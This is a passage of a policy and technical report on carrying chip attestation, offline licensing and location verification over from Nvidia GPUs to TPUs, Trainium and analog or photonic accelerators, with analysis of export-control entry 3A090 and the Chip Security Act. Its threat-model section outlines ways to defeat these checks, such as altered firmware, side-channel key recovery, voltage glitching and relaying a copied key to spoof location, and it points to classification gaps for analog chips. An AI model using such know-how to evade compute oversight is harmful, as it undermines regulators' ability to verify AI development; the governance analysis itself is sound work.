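# Extending on-chip attestation, licensing and location verification to AI accelerators that are not GPUs

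## What the mechanisms do and how non-GPU accelerators are built

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the matrix arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which come from Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and a few smaller companies make chips that multiply with electric currents or light. In recent years, AI governance researchers have proposed using accelerators to check or enforce rules. A chip could report how much computation it has done, stop working without a permit, or show that it is still in the country where its buyer said it would be. These features are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms. They are built into or attached to AI hardware, and they report or restrict how, where or by whom it is used.

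Most of the detailed proposals start from an Nvidia GPU, usually the H100 data-centre chip. They build on features the H100 already has: a secret key inside the chip, firmware (the low-level software a chip loads when it starts) signed by Nvidia, counters that record the chip's activity, and an enclave mode that shields data from the machine's owner. If AI computing moves off GPUs, whether these mechanisms still work will depend on what each one needs from a GPU, and on whether other accelerators have it or could have it.

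### The mechanisms, and what each needs from a GPU

A root of trust is the small protected circuit that holds a device's secret key, and the device's attestations depend on it. The chip signs messages with this private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. On the H100, the root of trust depends on a key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU at manufacture. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the circuit uses this key to establish the GPU's identity and check its firmware. Secure boot lets the GPU load only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware then blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. Nvidia has authenticated firmware since its V100 GPU, but it added the on-die root of trust only with the Hopper generation.

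Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the software it is running, which a remote party can check. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip combines it with a fingerprint of its firmware and settings, and the root of trust signs the result. The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the fingerprint matches an approved version. On an H100, attestation depends on both the fused key and signed firmware, because if the owner could load altered firmware, it could report a false fingerprint even on a chip with a genuine key.

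A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the machine's owner. Cloud customers use enclaves to process confidential data on rented machines. They could be useful for governance because a developer could prove something about a training run without showing anyone the model. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the enclave on Nvidia's H100 needs a host processor with its own enclave technology, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The host processor isolates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory, and encrypted data travel to the GPU through a staging area in ordinary memory.

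The main weakness of GPU enclaves is that they cover few chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey that rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, reports that GPU enclaves do not yet support work spread over several GPUs. Nvidia's white paper is more up to date on this point and describes enclaves of up to eight GPUs, still far fewer than the thousands of chips in a large training run. Traffic between the GPUs in an enclave is unencrypted in the Hopper generation but encrypted in the later Blackwell generation.

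Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless it holds a valid signed permit, which the chip itself checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes permits that a regulator issues and that expire after a set amount of computation. The chip checks the regulator's signature, adds the permitted amount to an allowance, and subtracts from the allowance as it computes. Designs can differ in what happens when the allowance runs out. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), outlines a version in which the chip throttles or turns off. Ansari cites a design from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance. Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already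 own, is a commercial precedent.

On a GPU, offline licensing depends on the device key, signed firmware and a trustworthy count of the work done. The key ties a license to one chip, so an owner cannot copy it to other chips. Signed firmware keeps the owner from deleting the license check.

The count is harder to get. The H100 already has performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to build a meter but also the weakest, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Nvidia switches these counters off in the GPU's full confidential mode, since an observer could use them to infer what the protected program is doing. A developer mode keeps the encryption but restores the counters, which makes that inference possible again. A regulator who wanted both full confidential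 mode and a count would need a meter that Nvidia has not yet built.

Ping-based location verification bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs it with its own private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after a time t can be at most c × t / 2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The bound is loose, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, but it is often enough to show that a chip is not in a particular country. Of the H100's features, this mechanism depends most on the device key, because an owner who copied the key to a small computer near the server could have that computer answer the challenges and send the chip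 anywhere.

Attestation and location verification do not depend on how a chip multiplies, but licensing does, through its meter, as do any rules that limit the amount of computation.

### Digital custom chips

Like GPUs, Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are digital, meaning they represent numbers as bits and multiply them with logic gates. They differ from GPUs mainly in layout. A GPU spreads its work over thousands of small programmable processors, while a TPU relies on a few large grids of multiply-accumulate units, called systolic arrays. A multiply-accumulate (MAC) is a multiplication whose result is added to a running sum, and nearly all of a neural network's arithmetic consists of these operations. Google's first TPU, which went into service in 2015, had one 256 × 256 grid. The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, stay in place in the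 grid while the inputs move across it. Each unit multiplies the incoming input by its weight, adds the product to a sum, and passes the sum to the next unit.

Later TPUs and Trainium chips surround their arrays with circuits for other kinds of arithmetic, stacks of fast memory, and proprietary links to neighbouring chips. An ordinary processor in the same server supplies programs and data. In principle these chips can support every part of the GPU mechanisms, since a digital chip can hold a key, check a signature and count its operations. The differences are in who holds the keys and who outside the company can check them, because Google and Amazon use security chips of their own design in their servers. This family also matters most at present, because some of the world's largest training runs already use it. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses both TPUs and Trainium.

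### Chips that multiply by physics

An analog core multiplies by physical quantities such as current or conductance instead of binary logic. The most common electronic type is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a small programmable resistor at each crossing. Its conductance G, meaning how easily current flows through it, stores one weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages V along the rows. By Ohm's law each resistor passes a current equal to G × V, and the currents in a column add up on the shared wire, so that column j delivers

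I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + … + G_nj × V_n

This is the sum that a neural network needs, and the circuit produces it without fetching weights from memory, which is why the approach is called in-memory computing. The California company TetraMem, for example, stores weights in resistive memory cells and computes inside the same cells (Peddie, 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). Its MLX300 holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights. The chip also contains a conventional digital processor, because the crossbar can do little besides multiply and add.

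A photonic core is an analog core that multiplies using light. Designs vary. Zhu, Fardoost and colleagues, in *Coherent General-Purpose Photonic Matrix Processor*, built one that mixes two laser beams, one carrying a matrix element a and the other a vector element b. Detectors measure the brightness of the beams' sum and difference. Brightness is the square of a beam's amplitude, and (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab, so subtracting one reading from the other leaves a signal proportional to the product, with the correct sign. When several wavelengths share the same path, one pair of detectors adds their products automatically.

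The drawback is low precision. In a 2 × 2 version running at 5 billion symbols per second, Zhu and colleagues measured an error of about 2% of the signal's power, which left about seven distinguishable levels, or roughly 4 bits. To handle larger numbers, they split each one into parts and ran the parts separately. They also corrected accumulated errors in a digital step, and with enough repetitions their matrix inversions became far more accurate than the core itself. A single multiplication in software can therefore take several passes of light.

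### One multiplication, step by step

Suppose a hypothetical chip has five photonic cores, each of which multiplies a 256 × 256 matrix by a vector one billion times a second (1 GHz), with 8-bit inputs. Each core does 65,536 MACs per cycle, so the five together do about 328 trillion per second, more than ten thousand times the throughput of the 2 × 2 core above. Suppose also that each core holds its block of weights in place while many input vectors pass through, and that the program needs to multiply a vector of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a plausible size for one layer of a language model.

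1. The host processor, an ordinary CPU, runs the AI program, reaches this layer and passes the job to the accelerator card. This stage is digital.
2. A digital controller on the card cuts the matrix into blocks that fit the cores. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix gives 256 blocks, so five cores need 52 rounds of loading. In the system of Zhu and colleagues the controller is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the owner can rewire with new firmware.
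3. Digital memory supplies the weights and inputs as bits. Photonic memories exist, but Zhu and colleagues put the power needed to update one at roughly a hundred times that of the multiplication itself, and the delay at ten times or more.
4. Digital-to-analog converters (DACs) turn the bits into voltages, which modulators imprint on the light. Each core needs 256 input channels. Here the numbers leave the digital world.
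5. The core multiplies and adds. This is the only stage that is analog from beginning to end.
6. Analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) read the 256 outputs of each core and turn them back into bits. An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers would need about 24 bits. Converters at this speed deliver far fewer, so the recorded result is an approximation that varies slightly from run to run.
7. Digital post-processing adds the partial results, sixteen for every number in the output, and corrects known errors. It also applies the nonlinear functions that separate one layer of a network from the next, which digital electronics handle more efficiently than light.
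8. A network link carries the output to other chips. The link may well use optical fibre, but what travels through it is digital data.

The analog part is therefore surrounded by digital circuits. Each core performs 65,536 multiplications for every 512 conversions at its edge, or 128 per conversion. This ratio makes the design economical because the converters consume much of the power. Keys, signatures and permits need exact bits, which an analog core cannot guarantee, so they have to be kept in the digital stages around it. A meter could count either the values that pass through the converters or the operations the controller orders. These points about keys and metering are inferred from how the hardware works, and no published design has yet tested them on a commercial analog chip.

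A crossbar chip like TetraMem's loads its weights into the cells once and may keep them there for months. A circuit monitoring the digital side would therefore have access to the weights only during loading, and afterwards only to the inputs and outputs.

### How mature these products are

At the end of 2026, analog and photonic accelerators are products or close to it, though none competes with GPUs or TPUs for training large models. Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, is probably the furthest along in photonics. On November 17 it unveiled a processor that computes Fourier transforms with light, and showed it running a language model together with an AMD GPU. The photonic processor replaced an attention layer, the component that relates the words of a text to one another. The press release *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (Photonics Online) describes the device as a co-processor that plugs into a standard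 server beside CPUs and GPUs. Q.ANT has begun a pilot with the cloud provider IONOS, and commercial systems are due in the second half of 2027 (Peddie 2026, *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*).

Analog electronic chips are further along but aim at small devices. EnCharge's EN100 fits the M.2 slot of a laptop or small computer and targets 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts (Peddie 2026, *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*). TetraMem has just sent the design of its MLX300, a chip for audio, vision and small language models, to the factory. Mythic, another analog chip maker, is combining with Videantis, which designs digital processors (Harold 2026, *Mythic and Videantis*). This is consistent with the design described above, in which an analog core needs a lot of digital circuitry around it.

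The photonic chips that ship in large numbers to AI data centres are data links. Semiconductor Today's *NewPhotonics and Tower begin high-volume shipments of laser-integrated, serviceable optical engine PICs* covers one such product. Lightmatter still describes itself as a leader in photonic computing, but the products it launched in October were optical connections for switches and servers (Lightmatter, 2026). A rule about "photonic chips" that did not distinguish links from processors would apply mostly to links. For now, any photonic processor that does serious AI work will probably sit next to a GPU, and the GPU's mechanisms will cover only the part of the workload that does not run on the photonic processor.

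### Who might try to defeat a mechanism

How strong a mechanism has to be depends on who wants to get around it. Ansari sets one standard of security for commercial firms and well-resourced non-state groups, and another for states.

A commercial firm might cheat to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Its attacks would mostly target software and firmware. It could load modified firmware where secure boot is weak, exploit bugs in the code that checks permits, or rearrange its work so that monitoring software fails to recognise it as AI training. Deterring such a firm only requires making cheating cost more than complying, and signed firmware and a root of trust like the H100's do much to achieve this.

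A well-resourced non-state group, operating where the authorities leave it alone, can also physically attack a limited number of chips. It can use commercially available equipment to measure a chip's power use or radio emissions closely enough to recover a key, or to disturb the supply voltage just as the chip checks a permit. Defences are still judged by how much an attack would cost, but they now have to be physical as well. Nvidia's existing features are not enough, since the company's white paper lists sophisticated physical attacks as outside their scope. Ansari doubts that the very small security circuits that one proposal would spread across a chip leave enough room for such defences, and considers a separate secure processor in a hardened enclosure easier to protect.

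A state has laboratories that can open a chip and probe or rewire its circuits with an ion beam. Ansari argues that nobody can do this to thousands of chips, and that a backdoor inserted at the design house or the factory is the more serious danger. The appropriate standard for states is then tamper-evidence, meaning that interference leaves a sign an inspector can find, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) had similarly recommended starting with tamper-evident chips where occasional inspections are possible, and moving to tamper-proof ones later so that inspectors need to come less often. It estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

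The argument that laboratory attacks do not scale is convincing for some mechanisms and weak for others. To defeat offline licensing, a state would have to break every chip it wanted to use, so breaking twenty would give it only twenty chips. A limit on how many chips may work together is more vulnerable because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a few compromised devices could bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate and pass training updates between them. Twenty broken chips in the right places might be enough to join thousands of intact ones, and an inspector who examined a random sample would probably miss them.

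## Deciding which accelerators a rule covers

A chip maker has little reason to build in a permit check or a location signal unless a law requires one, and a law has to define the chips it applies to. In the United States, the most important definition is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods that exporters may need a licence to ship. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, introduced the entry in October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China and rewrote it in October 2023. The Chip Security Act is a bill that would make companies verify where exported chips are, and as introduced it relied on the same entry.

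The definition is easy to apply to a GPU, a TPU or a Trainium chip. It is much harder to apply to a chip that multiplies with electrical current or light, because since 2023 the definition has covered chips with "digital processing units" and measured them partly by bit length.

### How the entry measures a chip

The most recent full printing of the entry is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its main measure is total processing performance:

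TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The exporter uses the highest figure that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The exporter adds up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest total counts.

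The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies that use non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the channel stands up like a fin or sits inside the gate instead of lying flat on the surface of the silicon. Foundries moved to non-planar designs at about 16 nanometres, so the area includes only advanced logic. The density measure covers smaller advanced chips, which a buyer could otherwise use in larger numbers.

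| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers do not design or market them for data centres. EnCharge's EN100, the analog accelerator for laptops, is probably exempt. If its 200 trillion operations per second are 8-bit operations, its TPP is 1,600, which is the lowest threshold in the table.

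These measures do not depend on whether a chip is a GPU. A note to the entry lists TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors, co-processors and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs, chips built for one kind of job) alongside GPUs. Google's and Amazon's accelerators therefore fall under the same thresholds as Nvidia's.

### The example chip

If photonic cores count, the hypothetical chip with five of them falls under 3A090.a whatever its density. Each core does about 65.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so with 8-bit numbers its TPP is 2 × 65.5 × 8, or about 1,049. The five cores total about 5,243, which is above the 4,800 threshold. With four cores, the total would be about 4,194, and whether 3A090.a covered the chip would depend on its density.

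If both the inputs and the weights have 4 bits, the total halves to about 2,621, and a data-centre chip's classification then depends on how much advanced logic it contains. Both must have 4 bits because the longer number sets the bit length, so a chip that multiplies 8-bit inputs by 4-bit weights counts as an 8-bit chip.

| Non-planar logic in the chip | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
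| up to about 440 mm² | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| about 440 to 1,640 mm² | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| more than about 1,640 mm² | below 1.6 | not covered |
| none | undefined | unclear |

The last row is realistic because a photonic die has no logic to count, and a designer could make the controller and converters on older planar processes too. The density would then be 2,621 divided by zero. A manufacturer could argue that a chip with no density cannot have a density of 1.6 or more, and the Bureau could answer that density grows without limit as the area shrinks. The manufacturer's argument seems better, since the entry deliberately leaves planar dies out of the calculation. The result is odd, though, because the chip would need no licence under this entry with a planar controller, but with a 50 mm² controller made on a non-planar process it would have a density of about 52 and fall into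 the strictest class.

These results come from applying the formula to an invented chip, and they assume that the entry covers analog multiplication in the first place.

### Whether an analog core is a "digital processing unit"

The 2022 version of the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, was much clearer. It had separate paragraphs for digital units and for "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" ones. Its list of computing units included analog multipliers and units based on photonics or on memristors, the programmable resistors found in some crossbars. An analog unit's score was its trillions of operations per second multiplied by a fixed 8, so the rule didn't require a bit length for it. A chip was covered if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second.

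The 2022 notes left the word "operations" open to more than one reading. Under the notes, a unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs, and each stored weight counted as an input. On a literal reading, an output that sums 256 products has 512 inputs and takes 1,023 operations. The example chip would have scored about 10,500, twice its TPP today. An exporter who treated each multiply-accumulate as a separate unit would have reached a different total.

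Companies complained that the term had no consistent meaning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed and replaced all four performance paragraphs, including the analog one, with TPP. In its replies to the comments on 3A090, the Bureau described the change as a simplification and did not mention analog chips, so the replies do not show whether it meant to release those chips from control. The replies are also an imperfect guide to the rule's text. In one, the Bureau wrote that it was keeping the data-transfer condition, but the 2025 printing does not include it.

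A company that wanted to export an analog accelerator would argue from this history that the rule does not cover it. In 2022 the Bureau used "digital" and "analog" for different things, and in 2023 it removed the analog paragraph and kept the word "digital". The current note lists in-memory processors, but that does not weaken the argument much, because the same list appeared in 2022, when analog units had their own paragraph, and some in-memory processors are digital.

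The Bureau could argue that the rest of the entry's wording covers analog accelerators. The entry applies to circuits "having one or more digital processing units", and nearly every analog accelerator has some around its cores. TPP is a sum over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", not only digital ones. On this reading, the digital controller brings the chip under the entry, and the analog cores then supply almost all of its TPP.

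The Bureau's reading is hard to reconcile with the sentence, which applies the TPP threshold to the digital units themselves, because the controller alone would fall far below 4,800. The reading also works badly when the parts are separate chips, as in the system of Zhu and colleagues, since a photonic chip sold without its controller might contain no digital unit.

The company probably has the better case on the wording alone. A careful exporter would still ask the Bureau for an advisory opinion before relying on that reading, because the control's purpose applies equally to a fast analog chip. The Bureau could remove the doubt by restoring a phrase from its 2022 text.

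### Whose bit length counts

If analog cores do count, the next problem is which bit length to use, because voltages and beams of light don't have one. The example chip's total of 5,243 is based on the 8-bit numbers that its digital-to-analog converters take. The core's accuracy may be much lower, and a manufacturer that used the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' core, roughly 4 bits, would report 2,621.

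Processing longer numbers in several passes does not raise a chip's TPP. With 16-bit inputs and 8-bit weights, the example chip needs two passes for each multiplication, so the speed halves, the bit length doubles, and TPP stays at 5,243. With 16-bit inputs and weights, it needs four passes, and TPP falls to 2,621.

The converter's resolution is the most sensible choice. The converter is the last point at which the inputs are numbers with a definite length, and an inspector can test its resolution, whereas accuracy varies with temperature, calibration and the manufacturer's measurement method. In a crossbar, the resolution of the stored weights would also matter. The 2022 rule made the choice unnecessary by fixing the multiplier at 8, and a revised entry could do the same.

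### What a foundry has to assume

A foundry or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip (roughly, one made at 16 nanometres or below or with non-planar transistors) must also presume that the chip belongs to 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It can overcome the presumption with a datasheet from a chip designer that the Bureau has approved or authorised. Under certain packaging conditions, it can also overcome it by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit rises in later years for packages without high-bandwidth memory.

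Transistor count is a reasonable proxy for the speed of a digital chip but a poor one for an analog chip, in which a single device can do a multiplication that takes a digital chip hundreds of transistors. The example chip's five cores hold only 327,680 weights at a time, and its electronics could stay far below 30 billion transistors while its TPP was above 4,800. Staying below that transistor count would clear the foundry of the presumption, but the chip's classification would still depend on its TPP, and so on the unsettled questions above.

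In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule extending the deadline for designers to apply for approval until December 31, 2026.

### What has changed since the 2025 text

Most of the later changes concern who needs a licence and how officials decide. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Guidance from June still uses 3A090.a and 3A090.b as the operative classes, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The licence requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered, so it also applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

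On November 16 the Commerce Department announced rules against the "remote access loophole". *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) describes how Chinese companies had used American chips through data centres in third countries. Such rules matter a great deal for TPUs and Trainium, because most customers rent these chips and never receive them. Anyone classifying a new chip should also check these rules for changes to the definition.

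### The Chip Security Act

An export licence controls the sale of a chip, while the Chip Security Act deals with what happens to the chip afterwards. Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025 in response to the smuggling of controlled chips into China (Reuters, 2025). The introduced version defined its "covered integrated circuit products" by export-control numbers, including 3A090 and the entries for computers that contain such chips. If the final text keeps this approach, any doubt about whether those entries cover analog cores will also apply to the new law, and a photonic accelerator outside 3A090 would not need a security mechanism.

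The duty applies to covered products that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one. It would cover TPUs that Google sends to its own data centres abroad, but not TPUs or Trainium chips that stay in the United States.

The bill's requirements have loosened. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 called for a mechanism "that permits location verification" within a year of enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a broader version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clauses, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. A "chip security mechanism" can now be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The options include periodic on-site audits, certification by the company that controls the chips, and ping-based location verification. The Commerce Department decides which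 to require.

News reports sometimes call the company's certification an "attestation", but it is unrelated to the signed statement a chip produces about itself. An auditor can count photonic cards as easily as GPUs, and a company can certify that it still has them. Only the ping needs a key in the device and a circuit that can answer. The Commerce Department could therefore apply the Act to analog and photonic accelerators without changing the hardware, though it would then learn only what auditors and owners report.

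The deadlines have also moved.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Rule requiring the stronger mechanisms | mandatory if found appropriate | optional, within 2 years of the assessment |
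| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |

If the bill became law this month, basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones until late 2030. Rehman objects to this pace. He also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The Commerce Department could easily address the second objection in its own rules by requiring some visits at short notice.

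The bill also limits what the government can demand. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a set area). The group describes this as a ban on kill switches, but the clause it quotes only stops the government from reading such a requirement into the Act. It does not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch. For offline licensing, the clause has nearly the same effect as a ban. A chip that slows down without a permit hinders its own functionality, so the Act could not be the legal basis for requiring one.

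The Chip Security Act's best chance of passage is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that senators were set to add the act and two other China-related bills to their version, over the Chinese embassy's objections. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for several chip bills that committee members want in the final package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His support removes a likely obstacle because the committee handles export controls. As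 of that date, the bills' inclusion was still a request, and negotiators were expected to release the final text later in December.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had been far more relaxed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account that they responded to the technical measures with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about this account.

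Foster's account is one side's memory of private conversations, but other evidence supports it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The CAIS Action Fund cites working prototypes on the H100 and a statement by Nvidia that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations reply that nobody has validated location verification across a worldwide fleet, and that many data centres have no outside network connection for a chip to use. The bill already allows audits and certifications for isolated data centres. The objection about scale is fair, although only deployment can produce the evidence the associations want.

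Almost all of this debate is about Nvidia's chips. The main evidence on other accelerators is a Reuters report, repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, that Alphabet uses a similar system to track its own TPUs across its data centres. Two unnamed sources described the system as protection against theft. The report suggests that a company can locate chips of its own design inside its own network, which is easier than proving their location to a government that does not trust the company. Neither side has offered evidence about analog or photonic chips.

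Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require operators to have a licence to run advanced GPUs and would prevent a chip from connecting until someone had verified the licence. This is close to the licensing that the Chip Security Act could not require. If the bill's text covers only GPUs, as press accounts describe it, it will not cover TPUs and Trainium chips. If it uses the definition in 3A090 instead, it will cover those chips, but it will be unclear whether it covers analog and photonic ones.

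## Taking stock of the security hardware in TPUs, Trainium and other accelerators

If a law did reach TPUs and Trainium chips, regulators would have to start with the security hardware already in those chips and their servers. Google and Amazon built plenty of it to protect customers' data from hackers, thieves and their own staff, and regulators could use much of it to check whether a machine is genuine and what software it runs. The obstacle is that the company operating the machines usually does the checking too.

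An accelerator gets its programs and data from a host server, and either of them can sign an attestation. If only the host signs, a remote party learns what software the host loaded but has to trust that the host is using a genuine accelerator.

### Parts and standards that several companies share

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that a chip maker can build into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists TPUs, along with CPUs and GPUs, among the chips whose firmware Caliptra protects.

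Each Caliptra block starts from a secret unique to its chip. When the chip powers up, the block hashes the firmware before that firmware runs, and derives a signing key from the hash and the secret. Different firmware produces a different key, which a verifier can detect. This is enough for attestation, but offline licensing also needs a way to slow or stop the chip.

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust on its own chip, and Google uses it in its Titan security chips. A Titan chip sits between a machine's processors and its boot flash, the memory that holds the first software to load, so it can check that software before the processors run it. However, Google Cloud points out that an attacker can get around a separate security chip by tampering with the slow wiring between chips, which is much harder when the root of trust is inside the accelerator.

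The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages a host uses to query a device. As in the H100's attestation, the device signs a random number and measurements of its firmware and settings. It also supplies its certificate and can establish a key with the host to encrypt later messages between them.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) covers the next step, letting the device into an enclave. It comes from PCI-SIG, the group that maintains the PCI Express standard for connecting cards to servers. Without it, an enclave must pass data through a staging area in ordinary memory, as it does with the H100. Under TDISP, the host first has the device lock its settings. The device reports them, and the enclave accepts or rejects them. If the enclave accepts, the device can read and write the enclave's memory directly over an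 encrypted link. If anyone then changes the locked settings, the device goes into an error state and loses its access.

Both standards are designed to let a device prove itself to the host, whose owner may be the party a regulator wants to check. The owner could withhold the device's responses, but could not forge them if the device signs a random number chosen by the regulator and keeps its key secret.

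### Google's TPUs in Private AI Compute

In November 2025 Google launched Private AI Compute, a service for phone features that need both a large Gemini model and private data, such as a recording or the contents of a screen. The model runs on TPUs in Google's data centres. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the chain of checks that protects the data:

1. A TPU server starts up. Its attestation covers everything from the first replaceable piece of boot code to the operating system, and rests on factory-installed keys in a Titan chip.
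2. Google's internal systems compare the attestation with reference values that Google keeps. If they match, the server receives credentials. If they do not, the other servers refuse to connect to it.
3. The user's phone opens an encrypted connection to a front-end server, after checking that the server can use the right secret key.
4. The front-end server passes the request to a group of servers that choose a TPU server for it. Before any two servers open an encrypted link, each checks the other's credentials. Google calls this bi-directional attestation.
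5. The TPU server runs the model and sends back the answer, and the system discards the data when the session ends.

Attestation establishes different things for the host and the accelerator. The front-end and intermediate servers run in enclaves on AMD processors, using SEV-SNP. The TPU servers use what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform", with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". This platform runs only attested software, and administrators have no command-line access to it. Google began extending its security hardware to TPUs with Trillium, the sixth generation, and calls the TPU part the Titanium Intelligence Enclave.

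"Comparable" fairly describes the data protection, but it is less reassuring for attestation. The attestation keys belong to Titan, which identifies a machine and its software. Caliptra may give newer TPUs their own identity, but Google does not describe the TPU die signing anything in this service. Most likely, the server proves what it loaded, and Google trusts the TPU because it built and installed the whole machine.

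### What the outside audit found

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, starting in April 2025. They examined the TPU platform as part of the overall architecture but spent most of their detailed effort on the software around it. AMD's enclave platform was outside their scope. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven findings, three of medium risk and none higher. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, and the third concerns identifying users from the timing of their requests.

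The audit is more useful to a regulator for its account of which components rely on which. The phone has the service's public key built in. Google's key store holds the private key and will use it only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the program that assigns work to machines across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation, so the phone relies on Google's systems to check the hardware's signature.

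Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee. Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data, for example by having Borg Prime issue false tokens to a modified server. This contradicts Google's public announcement, *Private AI Compute*, which promises that no one else can access the data, "not even Google". The consultants considered this risk unavoidable because a chip has to process the data unencrypted, and its designer could add a hidden way to leak them. They knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out.

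Stopping there is reasonable for privacy, since a customer mostly fears a snooping insider. But a regulator checking whether Google has declared all its training runs needs protection against the whole organisation, which this design does not provide.

Outsiders also have limited means to check whether components are intact. At the time of the audit, only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could do so. The consultants lacked the permissions to see for themselves how the service handled a crash, so Google showed them on a shared screen. Google does publish fingerprints of the service's software in a public ledger, and it has promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Trail of Bits, another security firm, lists a further audit of Private AI Compute dated September 2026. Inspecting the evidence would help a regulator more than another audit would,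 because the regulator could then repeat the check.

### The confidential TPU

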